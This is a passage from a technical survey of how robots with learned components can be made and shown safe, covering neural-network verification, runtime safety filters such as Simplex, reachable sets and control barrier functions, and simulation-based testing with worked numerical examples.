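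Only 31 of the 181 papers in the survey (17%) apply formal methods to at least one learned component. The yearly number has risen since 2018 but never exceeded six. The search terms included the names of the three leading methods, which may have inflated their lead over other methods. The survey covers only robots that move around, including cars, ships and drones, so it provides little evidence of how often makers of household robots or factory arms use these methods.

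### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no short list of states and rules, so its verifiers answer a narrower question. For every input in a stated region, does the output stay within a stated bound? For a network that recognises objects, the region usually contains all images that differ from one photograph, x₀, by at most ε in each colour value:

For every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: score(correct label) > score(any other label)

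To prove that a network responds safely to every input in a region, a verifier uses the limits on the inputs to compute limits on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then h must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the robot brakes whenever h is above 0.3, it brakes for every input in the region, including those nobody tested.

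The limits get looser as they pass through more layers. If h reaches a later neuron by two paths and the neuron subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. Better verifiers track how the neurons depend on each other and split the region into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with network size.

Research groups compare their verifiers every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30. In the table, a problem is settled when a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

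| Network's task | Parameters | What may vary | Settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Five measurements of the flight situation | 186 of 186 |
| Recognise objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The camera's position or angle | 99 of 100 |
| Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All colour values | 160 of 200 |

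The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. OpenVLA, an openly available learned policy from 2024, has about 7 billion, roughly 50 times as many. It is a vision-language-action model, which works from camera images and instructions in words. Such models rely on transformers, which are particularly hard to verify. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and OpenVLA is about 90,000 times larger than those.

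Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale, labels only 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the correct label is stable for only 35% of the images. A robot that recognised people this badly would be useless even with a proof that its network was stable.

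Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner and 955 from an early prototype. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if a tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that others can check independently, and an assessor should ask for such a proof before relying on a verifier's result.

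### Small pixel changes and new objects

Even a flawless verifier would prove little about how a learned component behaves in unfamiliar situations. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by one step out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. A toddler crawling under a blanket changes thousands of values, many by dozens of steps, so a proof about a photograph of the empty carpet or of a standing adult doesn't cover a photograph of the toddler.

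The room-recognition problems are closer to robotics because they vary the camera's position instead of changing each pixel independently. But the shifts are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A home robot walking at 1.4 m/s moves that far in about 7 millionths of a second. A verifier would need tens of thousands of proofs to cover one metre of walking with regions that small, even if nothing else in the room changed.

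Another set of problems defines the region of inputs by what the pictures show. A second network generates pictures of a car at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether the distance estimated from each picture stays close to the true one. The best tools settled 20 of these 21 problems. This kind of property is more useful, but it covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator for a home robot can't produce pictures of a child under a blanket, the proof doesn't cover that case.

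Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, attribute the difficulty of proving robots correct to the lack of a suitable language for stating the properties to be proved. "Do not harm humans" is too vague to prove, while a limit on pixel values is precise but has no clear meaning for safety. They consider an end-to-end proof for a whole robot computationally intractable, and suggest proving modules correct separately, with the assumptions about other modules stated in each proof.

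The aircraft network in the table shows why this could help. Its five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can state a property that covers a wide range of real situations. The best tools proved or disproved every property they were given within about two minutes. A robot's designer could give a safety network a few measured distances and speeds instead of a camera image, but another part of the system would then have to produce those measurements correctly.

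### What the theorem leaves out

A proof about a real robot requires that the model satisfy the property, and that every behaviour of the robot and its surroundings relevant to the property correspond to a behaviour of the model. Formal verification establishes the first requirement. The second is empirical, so engineers have to support it with measurements, tests and knowledge of the site.

In the corrected workbench model, people enter the zone only by crossing the outer strip. Suppose a technician has been repairing a cable under the bench, out of the sensor's view, and stands up inside the zone. No earlier message has slowed the arm, so it is still moving at full speed. If the message about the technician takes 0.2 seconds and braking takes 0.4, the arm stops after 0.6 seconds and breaks the limit. The theorem is still true because it applies only to the model, where nobody can enter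 from under the bench.

Unfamiliar situations often have this form. The designer could add the technician to the model and correct the design again, but only after thinking of the technician. A monitor can check some assumptions while the robot runs, for instance by measuring message delays, but it can't check an assumption that nobody has written down.

### Proving only the part that stops the robot

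The separate safety chain that lets an assessor ignore a learned policy's commands also makes a proof possible. The workbench model does not describe how the arm chooses its movements, so if the model's speeds and braking times are right, the proof holds for any policy, even one that moves strangely around an unfamiliar object.

Proving a small, independent component in this way is the best use of formal verification for today's robots, but it depends on the component's own sensors. The designer can split the 0.5 seconds into two requirements, that the sensor report every person within 0.2 seconds and that the controller stop the arm within another 0.3. A model checker can prove that the controller meets its requirement. For a laser scanner, a known failure rate and a fixed field of view can support the claim that the sensor meets its requirement. For a neural network that recognises people,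 as in Digit 5, the main evidence has to come from tests. If such a network misses one person in 1,000 and 100 people enter the zone each day, the arm fails to stop about once every ten days, even though the proven logic has no error.

For a humanoid, the proof also does not cover the balance controller that has to carry out the stop. Richer properties need other methods, such as the reachable sets and barrier functions that engineers use to check individual movements. If the property covers people and distances but not the open mug, the robot can stop as proved and still spill the coffee.

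## Proving each movement safe while the robot runs

A verified stop controller protects people whatever the learned policy does, but it can only stop the robot. A robot can do more work if software checks each movement before the motors carry it out. The learned policy proposes a movement, and a much smaller program called a safety filter accepts it, changes it or replaces it with a safe one. Engineers don't have to verify the policy, but the filter needs a model of how the robot and the people around it can move, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

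### The Simplex architecture

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a system that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one (recounted in Crenshaw, 2008). In this design, called the Simplex architecture, the high-performance controller does the work but may make mistakes. The simpler high-assurance controller can keep the machine out of danger, and a monitor selects which of the two is in control. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

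For example, a fast, untrusted program can sort a list, and a second program then checks whether the result is complete and in order. If it isn't, a slower program that has been proven correct sorts the list again. This is harder with a robot because it can't undo a movement, so the check has to happen before the robot moves and rely on a prediction of what the movement will do.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to guarantee safety. Engineers can verify the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. In Auto GCAS, for example, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the safety controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Or engineers can assume nothing about the safety controller and check each response it plans during operation, keeping the last one that passed as a fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for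 Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves the second approach safe. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

In the traditional design, the safety controller never gives control back once it has taken over. A robot at a shared workbench would therefore not return to its normal work after the first time someone leaned across. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network once it is safe, and retrains the network to behave more safely. Retraining doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

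### Checking a movement with reachable sets

A reachable set contains all positions that a robot or person could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on their motion. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, use such sets to filter the commands of a robot arm. Their filter repeats these steps every 4 milliseconds:

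1. Measure the position of each part of the person's body, allowing for the largest possible measurement error.
2. Expand each body part at the highest assumed human speed to get the person's reachable set.
3. Plan the next short piece of the policy's movement, followed by a complete stop along the same path, and calculate the space the arm would sweep.
4. Compare the two sets for every moment until the arm is at rest. If they never overlap, carry out the short piece.
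5. If they overlap, carry out the last stop that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It makes a movement only after a check confirms that it can stop safely at the end, so it always has a safe stop available, however long it runs.

For example, suppose a gripper moves at 1.0 m/s and can stop in 0.4 seconds, travelling 0.2 m as it does so. The position data are 0.05 seconds old and accurate to 3 cm, and a person's hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s. By the time the gripper stops, the hand could be up to 1.6 × 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.75 m from its measured position. If the gripper is heading for a hand measured 0.9 m away, it will stop 0.7 m from that position. This is less than 0.75 m, so the filter rejects the movement. If the gripper is moving away from the hand, it will stop 1.1 m from that position, so the movement can go ahead at full speed. A scanner with a fixed boundary,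 calculated from the standard's separation formula, would stop the arm in both cases.

### A learned policy beside a simulated worker

Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation on a six-joint arm mounted on a workbench. The policy learned by trial and error and chose a new target position five times a second. The filter ran 250 times a second, and each check took about half a millisecond. The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and using a wrench.

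With random goals, the unfiltered policy hit the person in about 20% of attempts, while the filtered policy never did. Both reached the goal in about 65% of attempts. About 10% of the filtered attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path. Late in training, the unfiltered policy still hit the person in about a quarter of its attempts, and it never learned to get past, while the filtered policy learned to go around. A collision ended the attempt, so the filter also gave the policy more chances to learn.

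The proof predicts no dangerous collisions, so their absence in simulation mainly shows that the program works as intended. It provides little evidence about real people, because the simulated worker followed a single recording, with small random changes to its position and starting time, and never reacted to the robot. The proof also assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s and that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

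### Allowing gentle contact

A robot arm that must stop before every possible contact spends much of its time waiting. Thumm, Althoff and three colleagues address this in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* with a filter called SARA shield. If the reachable sets of the arm and the person (the positions each could occupy) overlap, SARA shield limits the arm's kinetic energy to a value that the body part it might hit should tolerate. It also uses the sets to work out whether the person could be clamped against a table, a wall or another part of the arm.

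Clamping matters most for sharp tools. For a sharp edge against the chest, the limit is 0.2 joules if the person can move freely and 0.02 joules if they are clamped. In one of the study's tests, the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.31 and 0.10 m/s.

The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at the bench, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how much of its programmed path the arm would cover beside them. The table gives the results for a blunt tool, compared with an arm that has no filter.

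| Rule | Path covered | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Detecting anyone in the zone |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | The position and top speed of every body part |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | The same, plus injury limits, a map of surfaces and people not moving into the arm |

On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and the last-moment stop 55.9%. The researchers drove the arm into a force-measuring device with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand for these tests, so the results support the filter's speed limits but don't show that it can find people.

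Each gain in the table depends on further assumptions. The study claims to guarantee safety for any human motion, but its proof assumes that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. Someone reaching for a screw at 1.6 m/s can be hurt by hitting a slow robot arm, and the energy limit doesn't cover that impact. The study notes that most contact-limiting methods make the same assumption. That assumption is reasonable for a trained adult who can see the arm, but not for a toddler.

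### Control barrier functions

Instead of planning a complete stop, an engineer can limit how quickly the robot approaches danger. A control barrier function, h(x), is at least 0 when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. As h gets closer to 0, the limit on how fast it can fall gets lower. It can't drop below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and that curve never reaches 0.

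Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.2 m away from a person, so that h is the distance minus 0.2 m. If the person stands still 0.5 m away, h is 0.3 m. With α at 2 per second, h may fall at no more than 0.6 m/s. If the policy commands 1.0 m/s straight towards the person, the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s. Half a second later, the arm is 0.31 m from the person and may approach at only 0.22 m/s. The filter leaves sideways movement alone as long as it doesn't shorten the distance.

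A larger α lets the arm keep its speed for longer but then requires harder braking. An arm that follows the limit decelerates at α times its speed. At 1.0 m/s, an α of 2 requires braking at 2 m/s², while an α of 5 requires 5 m/s². If the arm can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the filter with an α of 5 will eventually require more braking than the motors can provide.

A moving person creates a similar problem. If the allowed closing speed is 0.6 m/s and someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm would have to retreat at 1.0 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. An engineer therefore has to prove that an allowed command exists in every state the robot can reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that an earlier filter, which used barrier functions nobody had formally verified, may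 work well but provides no guarantee of correctness.

### Choosing a method

| | Reachable sets with a checked stop | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The arm comes to rest, or slows enough, before any contact the model allows | h stays at or above 0 in the model, if an allowed command always exists |
| Computing cost | 0.15 to 0.41 ms per check in the bench study | Usually one small optimisation per command, but finding a valid h can be hard |
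| Conservatism | Allows for every movement the person could make before the arm stops | Depends on α, the margin and the assumed human speed |
| Humanoids | Needs a checked stop that ends in a stable posture | Needs an h that covers balance and the impact of each step |

Reachable sets are usually the better choice for a fixed-base arm near people, because the arm can always stop and standing still counts as safe. A barrier function suits a robot that has to keep moving smoothly, such as when guiding a tool along a surface, provided people nearby move slowly.

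Neither method is ready to protect people from a walking humanoid. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* leaves humanoids to future work. Its filter is fast because it checks one planned path and one stop, and a humanoid has no equally simple stop to check. The alternative is to calculate in advance every state from which some safe response exists. For a simplified car described by three numbers, a grid with 100 values for each has a million points. A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, each with a position and a speed, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁵⁸ points. Sun and colleagues call the exact calculation numerically prohibitive, so they trained a network to estimate safe-stoppability instead.

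A humanoid's slow stop also makes the method more conservative, because a person's reachable set keeps growing until the robot is at a standstill.

### Filters that learn what a spill looks like

So far, the engineer has had to write the harm as a distance or an energy. Nobody has a practical formula for the moment when sweets start to slide out of a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore train a filter on camera images. They start from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state s a value:

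V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over all actions of V(next state) }

The margin ℓ(s) is negative once a failure has happened. V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the safest action. A negative V(s) means failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet.

The researchers can't calculate V for a bag of Skittles, so they approximate it with three learned components. A world model compresses the camera images into a long list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier recognises latent states that correspond to spilled sweets. A third component learns V by trying out actions inside the world model, so the researchers don't have to spill thousands of real bags. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the next command, and a learned safety policy takes over if V gets too low.

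They trained all this on 1,300 recordings with a real arm, including 150 in which it picked up the bag and spilled sweets. They tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The improvement is substantial, but with so few runs the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be from 8% to 55%. The filter did not hinder a second, careful policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

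In a simpler simulation, Nakamura and colleagues tested a safety policy learned from images. They chose 250 starting states from which an exact calculation showed that a car could avoid an obstacle. The learned policy avoided it in 240 of them. A 4% failure rate is good for a policy that works from images, but the exact method guarantees success in all 250.

The researchers acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because each of its three components can be wrong. Even a perfect V would only describe the world as the world model represents it. The filter also needs examples of the harm it is supposed to prevent. Spilling sweets 150 times is easy, but nobody can collect recordings of burned children, so a home robot's filter would have to learn from simulations, dummies and cold liquids.

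### When reality doesn't match the model

In the barrier example, suppose the camera detects the person's body 0.5 m away but misses an outstretched arm 0.3 m nearer. The true distance is 0.2 m, so the correct speed limit is zero, but the filter allows 0.6 m/s. The gripper touches the arm after about 0.55 seconds, at 0.2 m/s. At that moment, the filter still calculates a safety value of 0.1 m, so nothing in its data indicates a problem.

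A reachable-set filter would fail in the same way. Both methods can handle a 3 cm position error if the engineer has allowed for it, but no realistic allowance covers a limb or a person that the sensors miss entirely. The SARA shield experiments used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. The researchers suggest that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it, but a home robot would also need a proven limit on those sensors' errors in cases such as a child behind a sofa.

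A normally safe response can also cause harm when a robot misperceives its situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that misclassified its situation and pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback for a car, and checking that the manoeuvre was available would not have revealed that someone was in the way.

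A robot may also recognise an unfamiliar object correctly and still mispredict how it will move when lifted. Nakamura and colleagues' filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and on a table covered with a black cloth, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. In one of those failed tests, the filter began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the world model had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

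The model omits other harms entirely. A filter that prevents collisions can approve a movement that carries an open mug of hot coffee over a toddler's head, as long as the robot stays far enough from the child. Hard braking can also spill the coffee, and Thumm and Althoff's arm can brake at five times its normal acceleration.

### What wider bounds cost

Defenders of safety filters can reply that most of these failures come from bounds that were too narrow, and that engineers can widen them. The reply is fair for human speed, but a bound wide enough for a running child also takes up more floor space. If the assumed human speed rises from 1.6 m/s to 3 m/s, the approaching gripper in the example must start to brake at a distance of 1.58 m instead of 0.95 m.

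Widening the barrier's margin works less well when the sensors miss a limb. Raising it from 0.2 m to 0.5 m gives the correct limit of zero for the unseen arm, but it also gives zero for everyone else at that distance, so the robot could never hand anybody a cup. A stricter designer could treat all space that the sensors can't see as occupied by a person. In a home, the robot would then have to act as if a child were behind every doorway and table, and it would spend much of the day standing still.

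Adding a second harm to the model makes the first one harder to avoid. Suppose the gripper carries an open mug and must brake at no more than 1.5 m/s² to avoid a spill. It now needs 0.67 seconds and 0.33 m to stop. The braking distance for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s rises from 0.95 m to about 1.5 m. If a person is already closer than that, the filter must risk either a collision or a spill. Putting a lid on the mug avoids this conflict without slowing the robot.

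Stricter settings don't always make a robot much safer. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with another learned method in a simulated task, in which an arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. Tightening the other method's risk threshold reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 28% to 22%, but the share in which nothing fell and the arm didn't finish rose from 4% to 70%. With their own filter, a block fell in 20% of runs and the arm completed all the others. Better prediction can therefore avoid the unfinished runs that a cautious threshold causes.

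A manager whose robot finishes 7% of its work has a strong reason to loosen the filter or switch it off. Makers should therefore publish the filter's assumptions together with the share of work the robot completes under them. SARA shield's 93% completion figure applies to adults at a bench who move at no more than 1.6 m/s and don't push into the arm. A maker of household robots would need to repeat the measurement with bounds that fit children and sensors a family could have at home.

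## Testing in simulation

Repeating the bench measurements for a household robot would require small children to run at it. A simulator avoids this by calculating how a virtual robot, a virtual child and their surroundings move. It can also run thousands of tests overnight and start each one from exactly the same position. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) maps 247 papers on robot testing. Of the 59 that focus on the test environment, 43 deal with simulation and 13 with real-world testing.

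### Describing the scenarios

A tester starts by describing each situation with parameters that software can vary. For a home robot that carries coffee past a toddler, the list might begin like this:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Toddler's speed | 0 to 3 m/s |
| Toddler's starting point | Anywhere within 4 m, including behind furniture |
| Floor friction coefficient | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Delay between camera and movement | 0.05 to 0.3 seconds |
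| Light | Dim evening to direct sun |
| Coffee in the mug | Empty to 1 cm below the rim |

The tester then defines pass and fail. Chur and colleagues use the example of a restaurant robot that must not exceed 0.8 m/s and must not crash into people. A program can check the speed limit directly, but the rule about crashes first needs a measurable definition. For the coffee robot, a run might fail if the robot hits the toddler, falls within the child's reach or spills a drink above 50°C. Each run should continue for some seconds after the robot stops, or the test will miss a child who pulls the mug down.

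Coverage measures how much of the described space the tests have reached. Dividing each of the six parameters into five ranges gives 15,625 combinations. As few as 25 well-chosen runs can include every pair of ranges, such as dim light with a fast child, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Even full coverage applies only to the listed parameters, which do not include the presence of dogs.

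Some testers of learned software measure test coverage by counting how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Zheng and colleagues argue that these counts are hard to interpret and correlate only weakly with the defects that testers find. They prefer to measure coverage of objects, spatial relations and interactions, which would include a toddler sitting under the table where the robot is about to put a mug.

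### Finding rare failures

In plain random sampling, the tester draws every parameter from the distribution expected in use and counts the failures. Nobody needs a theory of why the robot fails, but rare failures make the method expensive. For a failure probability p and a relative error e, the number of runs is:

N = (1 − p) / (p e²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. At ten seconds each, the runs add up to 32 years of simulated time. A thousand copies of the simulator running at real-time speed would need 12 days, and the developer would have to repeat the runs after retraining the policy.

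Falsification is a search for a simulated run in which the robot fails. The tester turns the pass rule into a margin, which is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails. If the gripper must stay at least 0.2 m from a child, the margin is the smallest distance between them during the run minus 0.2 m. Suppose the margin is 0.40 m when the child moves at 1 m/s and 0.15 m at 2 m/s. Both runs pass, but the margin is smaller at the higher speed, so the search program may try a faster child next. Engineers can study any failure the search finds, but the search doesn't show how often that failure would happen. If the search finds no failure, the robot may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions in which it fails.

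Importance sampling produces a rate from far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous conditions common in the test and then gives each failure a lower weight to correct for this:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, f is the scenario's probability in real use, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose the robot scalds a child only when three independent events coincide: a child runs into the kitchen, the floor is wet and a camera image arrives late. Each happens in one run in 100, so the robot fails once in a million runs. If the tester makes each happen in half the runs, one run in eight ends in failure. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the estimated failure rate is still one in a million. About 700 runs are now enough for a 10% error.

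This saving depends on knowing what causes the failures. Suppose the robot also injures someone by walking into a glass door, once in 100,000 runs. The 700 runs have less than a 1% chance of including such an accident, so the tester would probably report a rate 11 times too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error. The method also needs accurate real-world probabilities. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, object to importance sampling because that accuracy is hard to justify. A sensible tester would use falsification to find failures, importance sampling to estimate how common they are, and some random runs to catch causes that nobody suspected.

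### Searching for dangerous worker behaviour

Simulated people make the search for hazards harder, because they can do so many things and most of them are harmless. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger write in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) that brute-force and random searches are often unworkable for this reason.

A year later, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, searched for worker mistakes that would defeat a robot cell's protection. In the simulated cell, the worker fetches a workpiece, waits for an automated vehicle to pass, walks back and puts the workpiece down in front of a robot arm. A sensor mat detects the worker's return. The researchers deliberately built in safety flaws for the search to find.

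One cycle has six steps, and in each the worker can walk, pick up, wait or put down, which makes 4,096 possible sequences. Simple rules removed those that could not happen, such as putting down a workpiece never picked up, and left 266. The program could also vary the worker's walking speed and where on the table the workpiece landed.

The researchers scored the risk at each moment of a run. The score is zero while the robot moves slower than a threshold, typically 250 mm/s. Above that speed, it rises as the robot and worker get closer. On contact, it becomes 1 plus the collision force divided by the limit for that part of the body. A score above 1.7, meaning a collision at more than 70% of the force limit, counted as a hazard. The program first tried sequences with normal speeds and positions, starting with those closest to the correct order. It then adjusted the speeds and positions in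 the highest-scoring sequences to raise their scores further.

With 500 runs, this search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for a random search through the same 266 sequences. With 300 runs, it had no advantage, finding 16.9 against 17.2. A variant that chose sequences at random, but favoured those with higher scores, did worse than plain random search in both cases. The guided search therefore seems to help only if enough runs remain for the second stage. The researchers did not run an exhaustive search, so it is unknown what share of the hazards the 34 represent.

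The risk score would also treat a robot moving at 0.24 m/s as harmless, although the contact formula for robot arms gave a limit of 0.23 m/s for a chest clamped against a wall. The simulated worker could not leave the planned walking path, so the search would never test a shortcut behind the arm. Huck and colleagues present the method as an addition to expert hazard analysis and say that it can find violations but cannot guarantee that there are none.

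### Mapping where a walking robot falls

A single failure rate may not show when a legged robot is likely to fall, so Weng and colleagues look for the set of conditions in which a robot rarely falls. They tested six combinations of robot and controller in simulation, using the two-legged robots Rabbit and Cassie and the humanoid Digit.

Their program starts with a grid of conditions, such as current and commanded speed in steps of 0.2 m/s, and runs the robot for up to ten seconds from one of them. If the robot falls, the program removes that condition and any others that led to the same fall, then tests nearby. If the robot reaches a new condition safely, the program adds it. The program stops after enough safe runs in a row. A robot that falls with probability ε passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, so ruling out a rate above ε with confidence 1 − β takes:

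N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 2% and 99.9% confidence, this takes 342 runs. Across three sets of conditions for one Digit controller, the whole procedure averaged 619 runs, and the robot fell or failed to start properly in 116 of them.

The safe regions had surprising shapes. One Cassie controller survived 100 trials with a forward push of 40 newtons and a sideways push of 25 newtons from the left. When the sideways push came from the right, the robot fell in 5 of 10 trials. The researchers suspect the cause is a slight sideways drift in its walk, less than 5 cm in ten seconds. Another controller stayed upright when the commanded speed switched back and forth slowly or very quickly, but fell at frequencies in between, so a tester who tried only the two extremes would have passed it. Weng and colleagues add that Agility's own controller had a similar problem on the physical Digit, and that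 a firmware update seems to have fixed it.

A limit of 2% is far too weak for release, because a robot that changed speed 100 times a day could fall twice a day and still meet it. Demonstrating a limit of one in a million would take 6.9 million safe runs in a row. The 99.9% confidence applies only to one fixed set of conditions. A program that changes the set after each of a hundred failures has many chances to pass by luck, so an assessor should ask for a fresh 342 runs on the final set. Each added parameter multiplies the size of the grid, and the researchers let floor friction vary at random instead of making it a parameter.

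### Why simulated and real robots differ

The sim-to-real gap has several sources, and each can hide a real failure or create a false one.

| Source | Common simplification | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | One value for the whole floor | The robot stops in time in simulation but slides on a wet patch |
| Contact | Rigid objects with simplified shapes | A grip holds that would slip or crush in reality |
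| Delay | Commands take effect at once | At 1.4 m/s, a missing 0.1 seconds hides 14 cm of travel |
| Sensor noise | Small random errors | Glare never hides a person completely |
| Appearance | Clean surfaces and simple shadows | A policy fails, or succeeds, because the images look different |
| Human behaviour | A fixed path or a few actions | Nobody grabs the robot's arm to save a falling cup |

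Even ordinary dishes can be simulated inaccurately. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for modelling objects in which the simplified collision shape fills the hollow of a bowl, making it hard to stack another bowl inside. The same method gives objects the density of water. If the shape fills a 50 g plastic beaker that is 8 cm wide and 10 cm high, the beaker weighs about half a kilogram in the simulator.

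Engineers often randomise simulation parameters, so that friction, mass, delay and lighting change from run to run. This helps when the simulator contains the right physics but nobody knows the exact values. If a robot passes across the whole range, the result does not depend on guessing those values correctly, but the range must include the real ones. For example, a wheeled robot that brakes from 1.4 m/s as hard as the floor allows stops in 0.25 m at a friction coefficient of 0.4, but needs 0.5 m at 0.2. Tests that never went below 0.4 could not show that the robot would hit a child 0.3 m away on the more slippery floor.

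Randomising a simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. If it represents coffee as a solid block in the mug, no choice of friction or mass will make the coffee spill. Drawing each parameter separately also fails to reproduce how conditions occur together. A freshly mopped floor is slippery and reflective, so the robot may slip just when its cameras work badly. Widening every range makes a failure rate harder to interpret, because many runs may simulate homes that don't exist.

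The tester should therefore repeat simulated failures on the real machine, with a padded dummy in place of the child and cold water in place of the coffee. If the robot passes on hardware, somebody has to find out which simplification in the simulation caused the difference before dismissing the failure. The tester should also repeat some passing runs on hardware because, as Huck and colleagues point out, a hazard that is real but never appears in simulation is more worrying than a false alarm.

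### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Since late 2025, several groups have run the same learned policies in simulation and on real robots to see whether the scores agree. Most report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

One approach is to reconstruct a real place in simulation. For *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filmed each scene for a few minutes, turned the video into a realistic 3D copy, and added a virtual arm and objects. Verma and colleagues built two simulated copies of one robot cell from the same photographs and video. For one, they used measured object sizes and estimated each object's mass and friction. For the other, they followed the common method and used default values.

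Another approach uses a video model instead of equations of motion. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind retrained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow, and the policy reacts to those. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three conventional simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, against the same real-world tasks.

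| Study | Policies and tasks | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies, 6 scenes | 480 | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 policies, 5 tasks | Over 1,600 | 0.86 across four kinds of change, for one policy |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 1,115 | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 for the three simulators |
| Verma and colleagues | 2 policies, 5 tasks | 200 | 0.90 for the careful copy, 0.51 for the default one |

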